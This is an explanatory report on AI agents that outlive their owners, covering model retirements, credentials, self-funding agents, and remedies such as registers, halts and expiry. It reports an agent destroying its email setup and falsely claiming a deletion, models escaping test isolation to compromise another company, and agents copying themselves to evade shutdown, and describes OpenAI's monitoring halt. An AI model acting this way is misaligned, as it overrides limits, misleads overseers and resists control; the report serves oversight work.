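Wisconsin could not switch off its COBOL benefit system without a replacement, because unemployed people needed the payments. An agent that handles all of a shop's refunds is similarly hard to switch off. If it breaks, customers complain and staff get it working again, perhaps without asking whether its instructions are still right. The idle agents that the security vendor Arrakis counted were not needed in this way, but they probably cost little to keep. Model providers usually charge by use, so a company may never receive a bill large enough to make anyone ask what an idle agent is for.

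Old systems also survived because replacing them was risky, as Michigan and Florida found. Moving an agent to another model may take one line of code, or no work at all if the supplier does it. The greater risk with agents is that somebody changes the model without checking the result.

Unclear authority contributed to some of the older failures, though not to Robodebt, which ministers had the power to stop. Knight's technicians, for example, had no procedure for disconnecting the faulty router. An employee who finds an orphaned agent may also hesitate to shut it down, not knowing who relies on it. But a model provider can stop the agent without the company's permission, and usually without knowing the agent exists.

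### When the provider withdraws the model

Most companies use a model over the internet, and the supplier decides how long to offer it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* requires at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, less than 15 months after the date in the model's name. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly 12 months by the same measure.

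OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave six months for GPT-5, which will shut down on 11 December 2026, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to its schedule. OpenAI can also withdraw the tools around a model. It has scheduled its Agent Builder and a service that stored customers' reusable instructions to close on 30 November 2026. DigitalOcean, which hosts models for other firms, normally gives 14 days' notice.

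On Foundry, Microsoft's service for running models, a customer can let Microsoft move a standard deployment to a newer model or have the deployment stop when Microsoft retires the old model.

| Service | Normal minimum notice | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's own service | 6 months | Requests fail |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Requests fail |
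| Microsoft Foundry, automatic upgrades on | 60 days | A newer model takes over |
| Microsoft Foundry, automatic upgrades off | 60 days | Requests fail |

Whether a neglected agent stops or changes can depend on a setting that someone chose long before. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. Microsoft warns customers that a model's behaviour may change after an upgrade and advises them to test their applications, but a neglected agent is unlikely to be tested.

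Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building business agents, also replaces models automatically. According to a Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 were to move to Sonnet 4.6 from 30 May 2026, six months before Anthropic retired the older model on its own service. Administrators had a month to test the new model and could postpone the move once, by 30 days. Microsoft said that responses "may vary" but settings, connections and access controls would stay the same. An orphaned agent would therefore get a new model but keep its old instructions and permissions.

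Copilot Studio's default model also changes from time to time, and Microsoft uses it as a fallback when an agent's chosen model is unavailable. In contrast, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make, told customers that workflows using two retired Claude models would fail until someone picked a replacement. Failure is inconvenient, but it gives someone a reason to look at the workflow.

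### Why a new model can change the agent

An agent's written instructions leave a lot to the model's interpretation. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly, apply safety limits more aggressively, or read an ambiguous phrase differently. These changes are hard to predict: in Andon Labs' business simulations, a newer Claude model partly returned to misconduct that its predecessor had reduced.

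A model change can also affect an agent's memory. Many agents store notes from past work and search them when a new task comes in. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) found that changing the model could alter which notes the search returned, even though the notes were the same. For example, a customer's old complaint might still be on file but no longer come up when she writes again.

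Companies have procedures for reviewing changes that their own staff make. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that a provider's new model version falls outside these procedures, because nobody at the company has changed anything. The paper recommends suspending the agent until it passes its tests again. Microsoft advises companies to list every model they use, with its owner and upgrade policy, before they upgrade anything. Both measures require someone to maintain the agent.

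An upgrade can improve an agent, and most replacement models are more capable than the ones they replace. It is unclear how often an unreviewed replacement does serious harm.

### What developers do when a model ends

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how developers react to model retirements. Kim searched GitHub for changes that moved an application away from a retired model, and matched each one to the provider's announced dates. Many of the apparent moves were not real ones, so two researchers checked a sample of 300 and Kim used their labels to correct the totals.

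Of the 3,933 changes tied to models that had shut down, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. The checkers classed only 40% of these late changes as repairs to something in use. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were cleanups of model lists. The 82% is therefore not the share of applications that broke, and some of the applications may not have been in use.

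Of the changes made after the shutdown, only 27% came within a month and 55% within three months. The study included only applications that somebody eventually changed, so it would leave out an agent that nobody ever repaired. Neglected agents therefore probably stay broken for longer than these figures suggest.

Longer notice seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. In the unadjusted figures, 86% of changes came late for Claude 3 Haiku, which had 60 days' notice, compared with 14% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year. But 97% came late for an OpenAI vision model with six months' notice. The Assistants API was also unusual in that developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which may have encouraged them to plan. Notices can also go to the wrong person. Providers email the account that created the access key, and Kim notes that this account may belong to a contractor.

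An application does not always visibly stop when a request fails. In about 8% of the genuine moves, the surrounding software had hidden the failure. One dog-breed identification application answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A customer might take a long time to realise that no working model was producing the answers.

About 93% of the repairs only replaced the model's name in the code, and 4.5% of the repair descriptions mentioned a test suite. A developer can replace the name in minutes without opening the agent's instructions, so a repair is weak evidence that anyone has reviewed the agent.

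### The host, the credentials and the schedule

An agent also needs a computer to run on, and a hosting company will eventually cut off a customer who stops paying. This can end a hobbyist's agent soon after the hobbyist loses interest. At a company, the accounts department usually pays the bill whether or not the agent's owner still works there. The cost of a small agent is easy to miss in a much larger computing bill, so running costs do little to stop the agents that a company is most likely to forget.

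Some companies download a model and run it on their own machines, so no provider can retire it and they pay no outside firm to use it. An agent built on such a model is the closest to a COBOL system and could run unchanged for as long as its hardware and connections last.

Whether an agent stops when its owner leaves can depend on the type of credential it uses. Anthropic's *Admin API* explains that a personal key stops working when an administrator removes its user from the organisation. A workspace key, which belongs to a shared project area, keeps working. So does a key for a service account, an identity created for software, even after the person who created the account has gone. Keys can also have no expiry date. Companies have good reason to prefer service accounts, so that important processes don't fail when someone changes jobs, but using them also removes an accidental safeguard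 against orphaned agents.

The scheduler, which starts an agent at set times, can have a similar effect. Some services run each scheduled job in the name of a particular user, and the job fails once that user leaves. GitHub disables scheduled jobs in public code repositories after 60 days without activity. This rule saves computing and also stops some forgotten agents without anyone having to know about them.

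The software an agent connects to also changes. Starting with the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects any request that includes three old settings for controlling a model's output. A conventional program usually fails when another system rejects its requests. An agent may also fail, or it may look for another way to finish the job. In the OpenClaw experiment, an agent named Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it wiped its local email setup instead.

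When one part of an agent fails, the others usually keep working. An agent whose model was retired a year ago may still have a valid password for the customer database, and an attacker who finds the password can use it without the model. Retiring the model halts the agent, but someone still has to remove the agent's credentials and scheduled tasks.

### Twelve months of one agent

Suppose Priya, a manager at a furniture chain, sets up an agent to handle complaints about late deliveries. It runs every night and issues store credit when a delay has caused a customer "real inconvenience". It gets 100 complaints a week and approves 30, for an average of $40 each, or $1,200 a week.

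In month 3, Priya leaves, and the IT department closes her account and mailbox. The agent keeps running because it uses a workspace key. For the next six months it behaves exactly as it did before, and its monthly totals show nothing unusual.

In month 9, the platform replaces the agent's model, after emailing a warning to Priya's old address. The new model interprets "real inconvenience" more broadly and approves 60 complaints a week, which costs $2,400, or $1,200 more than before. Over the next 13 weeks, the chain gives away an extra $15,600. The finance department sees more credits but assumes that deliveries have got worse.

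In month 12, the agent's password for the credit system expires. The agent can still read complaints and send email, so it keeps promising customers credits that never arrive. After some angry calls, a colleague finds the expired password and renews it. The agent starts issuing credits again, using a model that nobody at the company has tested.

The agent has now gone nine months without an owner. One different setting could have changed this considerably:

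| Change to the example | When the agent stops issuing credits | Time without an owner by then |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a personal key | Month 3 | None |
| The old model fails and nothing replaces it | Month 9 | 6 months |
| None | Month 12 | 9 months |
| The password never expires | When something else fails | No fixed limit |

Stopping early also causes problems. If the agent had run on Priya's personal key, complaints would have gone unanswered from the day she left. For an agent that issues credits, stopping is probably the better failure, since customers would soon complain. It would be worse for an agent that monitors a vaccine freezer.

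The new model could also have been stricter and approved only ten complaints a week. The chain would have saved money, so nobody in finance would have had much reason to investigate, even though customers who deserved a credit were being refused.

### Agents that could pay for themselves

All these limits depend on a company that can refuse service or stop paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if an agent did not need a sponsor. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as one that earns enough to pay its own running costs, works without continuing human involvement, adapts to change, and can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down.

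In general terms, such an agent would do paid work online and receive cryptocurrency, digital money that someone can hold without a bank account. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, so software can hold it without being a legal person. The agent would spend its earnings on a model, computing and storage. It could keep going as long as

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

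An agent that meets this condition could still be stopped. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by revoking its credentials. At the second, the agent pays for itself, but its host can still shut it down. At the third, the agent starts copies elsewhere faster than others can remove them. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change.

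Qu and colleagues think such agents could come soon but acknowledge that no complete one exists. They cite one developer's report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model maker's figure of about a dollar an hour to run an agent. At that rate, running for a whole week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else, so the margin might be narrow. The two figures come from different systems, and both come from people with something to promote.

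In a 2025 test, leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the many bankruptcies in CEO-Bench, a 2026 simulation of a software company, suggest that an agent may still struggle to fund itself.

### Real deployments and design fiction

Partial versions already exist, such as Spore.fun, a deployment of agents based on language models that launched in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. Some lines of agents survived and others died out, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. The agents also exploited quirks of the platforms they used.

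Spore.fun runs on a blockchain, a shared record copied across thousands of independent computers. The agents' keys are stored in sealed hardware, so even the person who launched an agent can't read them. Truth Terminal, another real example, is a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues consider most such projects fragile because they usually have one source of income, typically a joke cryptocurrency, and a platform can ruin them by changing its policies.

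Much of the writing about agents that outlive their owners is fictional. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of design fiction, which uses a realistic object from an imagined future to raise questions about the present. Its object is a technical standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. The two authors then looked for ways to defeat their own rule. Someone must certify that an owner has died, so a false certificate could transfer a living person's agents. An agent might also pass itself off as a human heir. They found no version of the rule that solved the problem, though they both attacked and defended it themselves, with help from language models.

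The realistic part of the fiction is how an owner could disappear. An owner can die or lose the key that controls the agent, and a group that owns an agent by vote can stop voting. The blockchain would not show whether an owner had died or just not logged in. Hu and Fangting say such an agent could go bankrupt but not die, because anyone could revive it years later by sending it money. They call ownerless agents "feral", like domestic animals that have gone wild.

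In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine agents that begin work when their owners die. On the project's working website, people draft instructions for such an agent and rehearse them in a simulation. One participant wanted the agent to keep retouching their social media photos forever. The project never activates the instructions, so it is evidence of what some people would ask for, but not of how an agent would carry out those requests.

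Botao Amber Hu co-wrote both works of fiction and the case study of Spore.fun that they cite as real-world support. The description of Spore.fun is plausible, but an account from someone outside this small group would strengthen it.

### Liability without a reachable owner

Courts do not treat software as a legal person, so someone harmed by an agent has to hold a person or company responsible. Qu and colleagues mention a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a lawsuit against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. Hu and Fangting argue that logging, oversight and liability all assume an owner who can be found. If the owner is dead or anonymous, a court may have nobody to order to stop the agent or pay for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter someone who expects to stay anonymous.

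One proposal is to give such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. This could shield developers, who might launch a risky agent and then blame it for the harm. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let authorities seize an agent's money while holding liable anyone who materially enables its deployment or benefits from it. Seizing the money would be difficult if only the agent had the key to its wallet.

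A sceptic can reply that few of these agents exist, that most could not cover their own costs for long, and that they still need somebody to sell them computing and accept their money. Hu and Fangting list ways to isolate an agent that nobody can switch off: websites can remove it, issuers of some digital currencies can freeze its funds, and data services can refuse to supply it. Even a blockchain can change if enough people agree. In 2016 the users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, altered the whole network to stop one faulty program, although the decision split them.

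Qu and colleagues answer that an agent need only be profitable in one narrow trade, or some of the time. They add that outside control would make such agents rarer without eliminating them, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. This is a fair reason to prepare, but it does not show that such agents are likely to become common. An agent that uses several suppliers is harder to stop, but each supplier is still a company subject to court orders. The sceptic's case is strongest for an agent that needs the most capable commercial models, and weaker for one that needs only a model anyone can download.

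For ordinary company agents, the problem is much smaller. When Priya leaves the furniture chain, the agent loses its accountable owner inside the company, but customers can still complain to the chain or sue it. Agents that individuals run anonymously on ordinary services fall between these two extremes and are a more realistic problem. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous without a blockchain, and the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent attacked learned how it had been run only because the operator chose to write to him.

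Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software offer little guidance on ownerless agents, because the people they harmed knew which government to sue.

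## Remedies and the evidence that they work

Most companies that run agents are easy to find and sue, so they have reason to deal with a neglected agent before it harms anyone. The failures of older systems suggest several remedies, but nobody in these cases compared organisations that used a remedy with similar ones that did not. Inquiries usually found that a check was missing, and after a failure it is easy to name a check that would have caught it. The better evidence comes from the few places where a remedy was already in use and somebody recorded the result.

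### A register, and an owner with a successor

A register of running systems records what each one does, who owns it, which accounts it uses and when somebody last reviewed it. Without a register, people can't review a forgotten agent because they don't know it exists. In a podcast interview, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine-learning models built into other products to asbestos, which is useful until people discover the problem and have to work out where it is (*Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He argued for labelling models as people install them.

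The British trading firms' inventories show that good registers are possible, but public registers have been worse. US agencies' AI inventories have large gaps. Britain made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. These registers rely on busy staff to fill in forms, and leaving a system out doesn't stop it from working.

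A company can get better records by refusing credentials to any agent that is not on its register. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, instead let any program register itself and receive credentials without naming a responsible person or company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes this arrangement and also points out that services often log an agent's actions as if its user had taken them. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online. A credential that names both the agent and the user would let an investigator trace a strange refund to a particular agent and then look up its owner.

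The owner's name goes out of date when that person leaves. Companies already handle departures for human accounts with SCIM, a standard that lets a personnel system cut off an employee's access to many programs at once. A draft extension would give each agent its own record that lists its owners. When Priya left the furniture chain in the earlier example, such a system could have offered her refund agent to a named deputy and suspended it if the deputy declined.

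South's paper proposes designs but does not measure whether they reduce harm, and a company that sells login software supported the work. The designs are also a remedy only for orphaned agents. They would not have fixed Robodebt, because the people in charge knew about its fault and kept it running.

### Linking instructions to the rules behind them

To prevent a rule gap, an organisation can keep a map from each law or policy to the parts of the system that carry it out. A shop's map might link its refund policy to a sentence in the agent's instructions, a spending limit in the payment system and the wording of an email. When the policy changes, someone can use the map to find all three.

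Somebody has to check the map after every change, including those that seem harmless, as the amendment behind Australia's unlawful cancellations did.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's bills, now tells officials who request a bill involving administrative decisions to consider how computers will be used to make them. Under OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), if a system will make a decision under legislation, the law must expressly authorise it, and the officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department before drafting starts. In 2021, this could have forced the policy staff and lawyers to talk about the software, which the officials had failed to consider. The guidance is too recent to have a record, and it does nothing about an old system until somebody proposes to amend the law behind it.

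Agents make part of this work easier, because a lawyer can read an agent's plain English instructions much more quickly than 8.6 million lines of COBOL. But another model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the map also needs a set of test cases with the correct answers under the current policy. Whenever the policy, the instructions or the model changes, staff can correct any answers that a new policy has made wrong and then rerun the cases. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun's operator allowed, would soon make the map useless, so only people should be able to edit them.

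### Limits enforced outside the agent

An agent's written instructions can be as ineffective as Knight Capital's position limit, which nobody had connected to the router. An instruction such as "Never refund more than $200" prevents larger refunds only if the model follows it every time.

South recommends putting a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it uses. The checkpoint intercepts each request, and a separate service allows or refuses it under rules that the agent can't change. The company can set a budget, a limit on requests per minute or a list of permitted data. The best evidence for such limits comes from trading firms, though it doesn't show how much loss they prevent.

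Credentials can also expire after a set number of actions. Suppose a faulty agent issues a $200 refund every second. A credential that lasts an hour would let it give away $720,000 (3,600 × $200), while one that allows only 50 refunds would limit the loss to $10,000, even if nobody noticed. South suggests these limits because a cancellation can take time to reach every system that accepts the credential.

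An agent that can hand work to other agents could multiply its refund allowance. If it started ten helpers with 50 refunds each, the possible loss would rise to $100,000, so the helpers should share the original allowance. Agents that click through a website as a person would can also bypass checkpoints that cover only requests between programs.

Unlike a COBOL program, an AI agent may look for a way around a limit. OpenAI describes a serious example in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026. During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is poor evidence of what an ordinary refund agent would do, but it is still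 a good reason to give an agent's credentials no access to the checkpoint.

South expects people who must approve every action to start approving requests by reflex when agents make thousands of decisions a day. A limit lets routine actions through so people can focus on unusual ones.

### A halt that somebody has tested

The fastest published time for halting a model is OpenAI's, and it applies to the company's own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system supplements the sandboxes and monitoring described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an earlier alert had failed to produce the expected stop.

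凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works:

1. Monitoring software checks a model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the computers running the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse if it does not.

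The 35 seconds arise because those computers store recent permissions briefly instead of checking again for every request. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all the jobs it covers until it works again.

Deciding to halt a job can take people much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts were false before they were expected to pause the activity. At those limits, a job could run for about an hour before the 35-second halt began, which is longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight lost $460 million. Automatic pauses avoid most of this delay for the cases they cover.

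An ordinary company has nothing like Control Room, which covers OpenAI's research jobs. OpenAI uses separate arrangements for the models it sells to the public. At the other extreme, Summer Yue, a Meta safety researcher, had to run to the computer when her agent began deleting her emails. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her as saying, "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

A company can usually stop its agent by cancelling the key the agent uses to access its model, provided that somebody knows which key it is and no other agent needs it. This may still leave programs running, such as the two background programs that the agent Ash started in the OpenClaw experiment. To halt an agent completely, the company also has to cancel its scheduled tasks, stop any programs it has started, and block its access to other systems.

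Someone then needs to check the systems the agent acts on to confirm that the halt worked. The agent's own report is not enough, since the agent Ash falsely claimed to have deleted an email. An order to staff is not enough either, since some of Australia's penalties continued despite the pause.

The commentator Alex Goryachev suggests asking any company with agents who can stop one outside office hours and when someone last tested the shutdown process from start to finish. He believes most companies could not give a date for their last test, though he cites no survey. A drill costs little and lets the company measure, and work to reduce, the number of minutes between an alert and a stopped agent.

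### Expiry unless somebody renews

Zittrain worried that an agent might keep running long after the person who started it had gone. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance and walk away. A regular bill normally gives customers a chance to reconsider and leaves a record that can be traced to them, but prepaying removes both.

Zittrain took his remedy from internet traffic. The internet moves data in small packets, which pass from one router to the next until they reach their destination. A mistake in the routers' settings can send a packet round in circles, so each packet carries a number called its "time to live". Every router reduces this number by one, and the router that brings it to zero throws the packet away. He proposed that an agent should likewise stop after a certain number of steps and "chill out until it is reanimated through human intervention". Some kinds of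 agents could have more steps than others. The number would be visible, so a website might be wary of an agent that arrived with a million steps left.

Routers count a packet's hops, and the packet can't reset the count. An agent's steps also need an outside counter, such as its model provider, its host or the checkpoint that enforces its limits. Anyone who runs an agent on their own computer could leave out the counter. Zittrain suggested capping the legal liability of people whose agents carry identifying labels, and a similar reward might encourage people to set an expiry for their agents.

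A step limit is a poor safeguard against neglect. With a limit of 10,000 steps, an agent stuck in a loop at one step a second would stop in under three hours, but an orphaned agent that takes ten steps a night would run for 1,000 nights, or almost three years, while the law and the company's policies changed. An agent therefore needs an expiry date to catch neglect as well as a step limit to catch loops.

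One objection to automatic expiry is that it may stop a service that is still needed. If an agent that monitors a vaccine freezer expires during a holiday weekend, that could do more harm than leaving it unmaintained for years. Robodebt's markers for vulnerable people could lapse automatically, which is a real example of harmful expiry.

Most of this risk comes from letting everything expire at once. A company can let an agent's powers lapse but keep its protective functions running. The freezer agent, for example, could lose permission to change the temperature but still sound the alarm. Warnings should go to a role, such as the duty manager, rather than to a named person, because a person's mailbox can be closed, as Priya's was at the furniture chain. If stopping an agent would always be dangerous, a missed renewal should alert a senior person and leave the agent running until someone takes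 over its work.

Reviewers can also start renewing agents without checking them. A company with 500 agents that spends half an hour reviewing each one every three months would need 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. If 44% of its agents had been idle for 180 days, as in the Arrakis count, letting those lapse first would leave 280 agents and cut the work to 560 hours. Some rarely used agents, such as those for emergencies, would need an exception.

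The evidence that making agents expire would work is mostly indirect. Internet packets have carried a time to live for decades, which keeps them from circulating forever, and Zittrain credits it with preventing massive problems. GitHub disables scheduled workflows in public repositories after 60 days without activity, which also stops some forgotten agents. Neither example shows how often people would lose an agent they still needed because it expired.

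### Removing an agent for good

Knight stopped using Power Peg without removing it. The equivalent mistake with agents is to end a session and assume the agent is gone.

South separates revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. Revoking access ends the current session, much as logging a person out does. The agent may still be registered, and other systems may still trust it, so someone could bring it back or misuse it. Removing its identity deletes the central record, cancels every credential tied to it, and sends all connected systems an instruction to remove it from their access lists. Someone must also transfer or close whatever the agent owned, such as stored files.

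Some credentials are hard to cancel because their design lets an agent make a more limited copy and pass it to a helper without contacting the system that issued the original. That system may have no record of the copy, so cancelling the original may not promptly stop the helper. South calls this problem largely unsolved, though standards for sending cancellation notices between systems are in development. For now, the practical protections are short expiry times and limits on the number of actions.

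Like the police cameras in Grass Valley, an agent can come back if it is still on a list of things that should be running. Retiring an agent should therefore include removing it from schedulers and automatic repair tools, and somebody should check for activity a week or a month later. The company should keep the agent's logs after deleting its identity, because people may still complain about its decisions.

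### Outside review, complaints and money

Outside pressure has the strongest record of ending harmful systems that their owners wanted to keep. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, blamed Robodebt's survival on failures of internal and external accountability. Its *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* called for continuous monitoring and clear ways for people to get redress. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the royal commission had also wanted departments to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

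A review based only on what the system's owner chooses to show can make matters worse, as the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt did. Reviewers should therefore ask for records and not rely on assurances.

People use a complaints route when they know that a system has decided something about them. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that an Australian department received 834 requests to review the results of an aged-care assessment tool introduced the previous November. Working out how often the tool was wrong would also require the total number of assessments and the number of successful requests, but the department can still examine the 834 cases for a common fault.

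The first step with an AI agent is to tell people they are dealing with one. Complaints should go to someone other than the agent's owner, and to an inbox the agent doesn't handle, or the agent may answer complaints about itself. A company also needs to check some decisions nobody complained about, because customers who receive too large a refund will rarely report it.

These remedies need a maintenance budget, which Australia's penalty system lacked. In its policy paper, OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among security problems that have persisted for decades, and asks governments to require organisations that deploy AI to secure the systems they control. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered. At that rate, an agent that uses $500 of computing a month would need another $100 for monitoring. An ordinary agent may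 need less computing for monitoring, but the estimate leaves out staff time, which would probably cost more.

The staff who ran Robodebt spent much of their effort on the wrong repairs. A maintenance budget is therefore more useful if it funds specific tasks, such as rerunning the test cases after every policy change.

### What the law requires after launch

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, although it has the clearest reason to regulate them. In 2023 the government accepted the royal commission's recommendations to consider a legal framework and a body to audit automated systems. It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the framework reappeared in a list of the government's priorities (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within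 federal agencies*, 2026).

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that September. She complained in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the framework recommended after Robodebt still did not exist. The bill would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and would let humans override it. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, which was the fault in the penalty software. Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan.

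Narrower measures have moved faster. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies in Australia must include key details about automated decisions, according to *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Senate has also passed a bill requiring the aged-care tool to support assessors' judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an agent accessed a Medicare data portal, iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

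Disclosure alone would not have revealed the unlawful cancellations. People could have known software was involved without knowing that Parliament had changed one word of the law. A duty to recheck each system when the law it applies changes would address that fault more directly.

The EU's AI Act imposes specific duties after launch, but only for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for public benefits and hiring. Suppliers must keep collecting data on how these systems perform. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and suspend their use if there is reason to think they pose certain serious risks. The duties for uses such as benefits and hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

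Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before launch, make particular people accountable, and keep monitoring the agent after launch. The framework covers several of the remedies in this section, but it is voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments in February 2026 on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Industry groups are working on related standards. Tech Policy Press' *The internet was built for human agency* describes both an authorisation framework for the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different vendors work together. Such standards can make it easier to identify and remove an agent, but someone at the company still has to decide when to remove it.

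### Reviewing one agent

Suppose a company that rents out 2,000 flats uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. The agent reads tenants' requests day and night, judges their urgency, and books contractors for up to $400 a job. It closes a request if the tenant does not answer a follow-up email within five days. It books about 180 jobs a month at an average of $250 each, or about $45,000 a month.

The agent's permission to book repairs expires on 30 November. Early that month Amara, who works in compliance and has no stake in the repairs budget, reviews it.

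| Question | What Amara finds | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone still need it? | Yes, because no staff handle requests at night | Keeps night bookings |
| Who owns it? | Luis, who changed departments in May and has no successor | Makes the head of repairs its owner and names a deputy |
| Have the rules changed? | In July the city cut the deadline for heating repairs from 72 hours to 24, but the instructions still give 72 | Corrects the instructions and tests them on 100 old requests |
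| Has the model changed? | Yes, in August, and nobody tested the new one | Uses the same 100 requests to check its judgement of urgency |
| What can it reach? | The booking system, and tenants' bank details left over from an old task | Removes its access to the bank details |
| How much could it spend in a day? | There is no daily limit | Sets the booking system to refuse more than 15 jobs a day, or $6,000 |
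| Can staff stop it? | A drill took 50 minutes, because a scheduled task restarted it | Gives the night supervisor a tested way to stop both |
| What do tenants complain about? | Closed requests, in emails to an inbox that the agent answers | Turns off automatic closing and opens a separate complaints address |

Amara worries most about the closed requests, because the agent assumes a repair is no longer needed when the tenant doesn't reply. She phones the tenants who made 20 of these requests and learns that nine still need the repair. The agent has closed 180 requests in six months, so about 80 tenants may still be waiting. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 120, so the company contacts all 180.

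Amara renews the agent for 90 days with these limits. Full renewal would be premature because nobody has seen the corrected version in use, and retiring it now would leave tenants without heating on winter nights. If nobody renews it after 90 days, it will no longer be able to book contractors and will forward every request to the night supervisor's phone.

If the head of repairs had refused to take responsibility for the agent, Amara would have retired it. The company would first have moved night requests to a staffed telephone line. It would then have cancelled the agent's scheduled tasks, deleted its identity and credentials, and checked the booking system a week later for any new jobs under its name.
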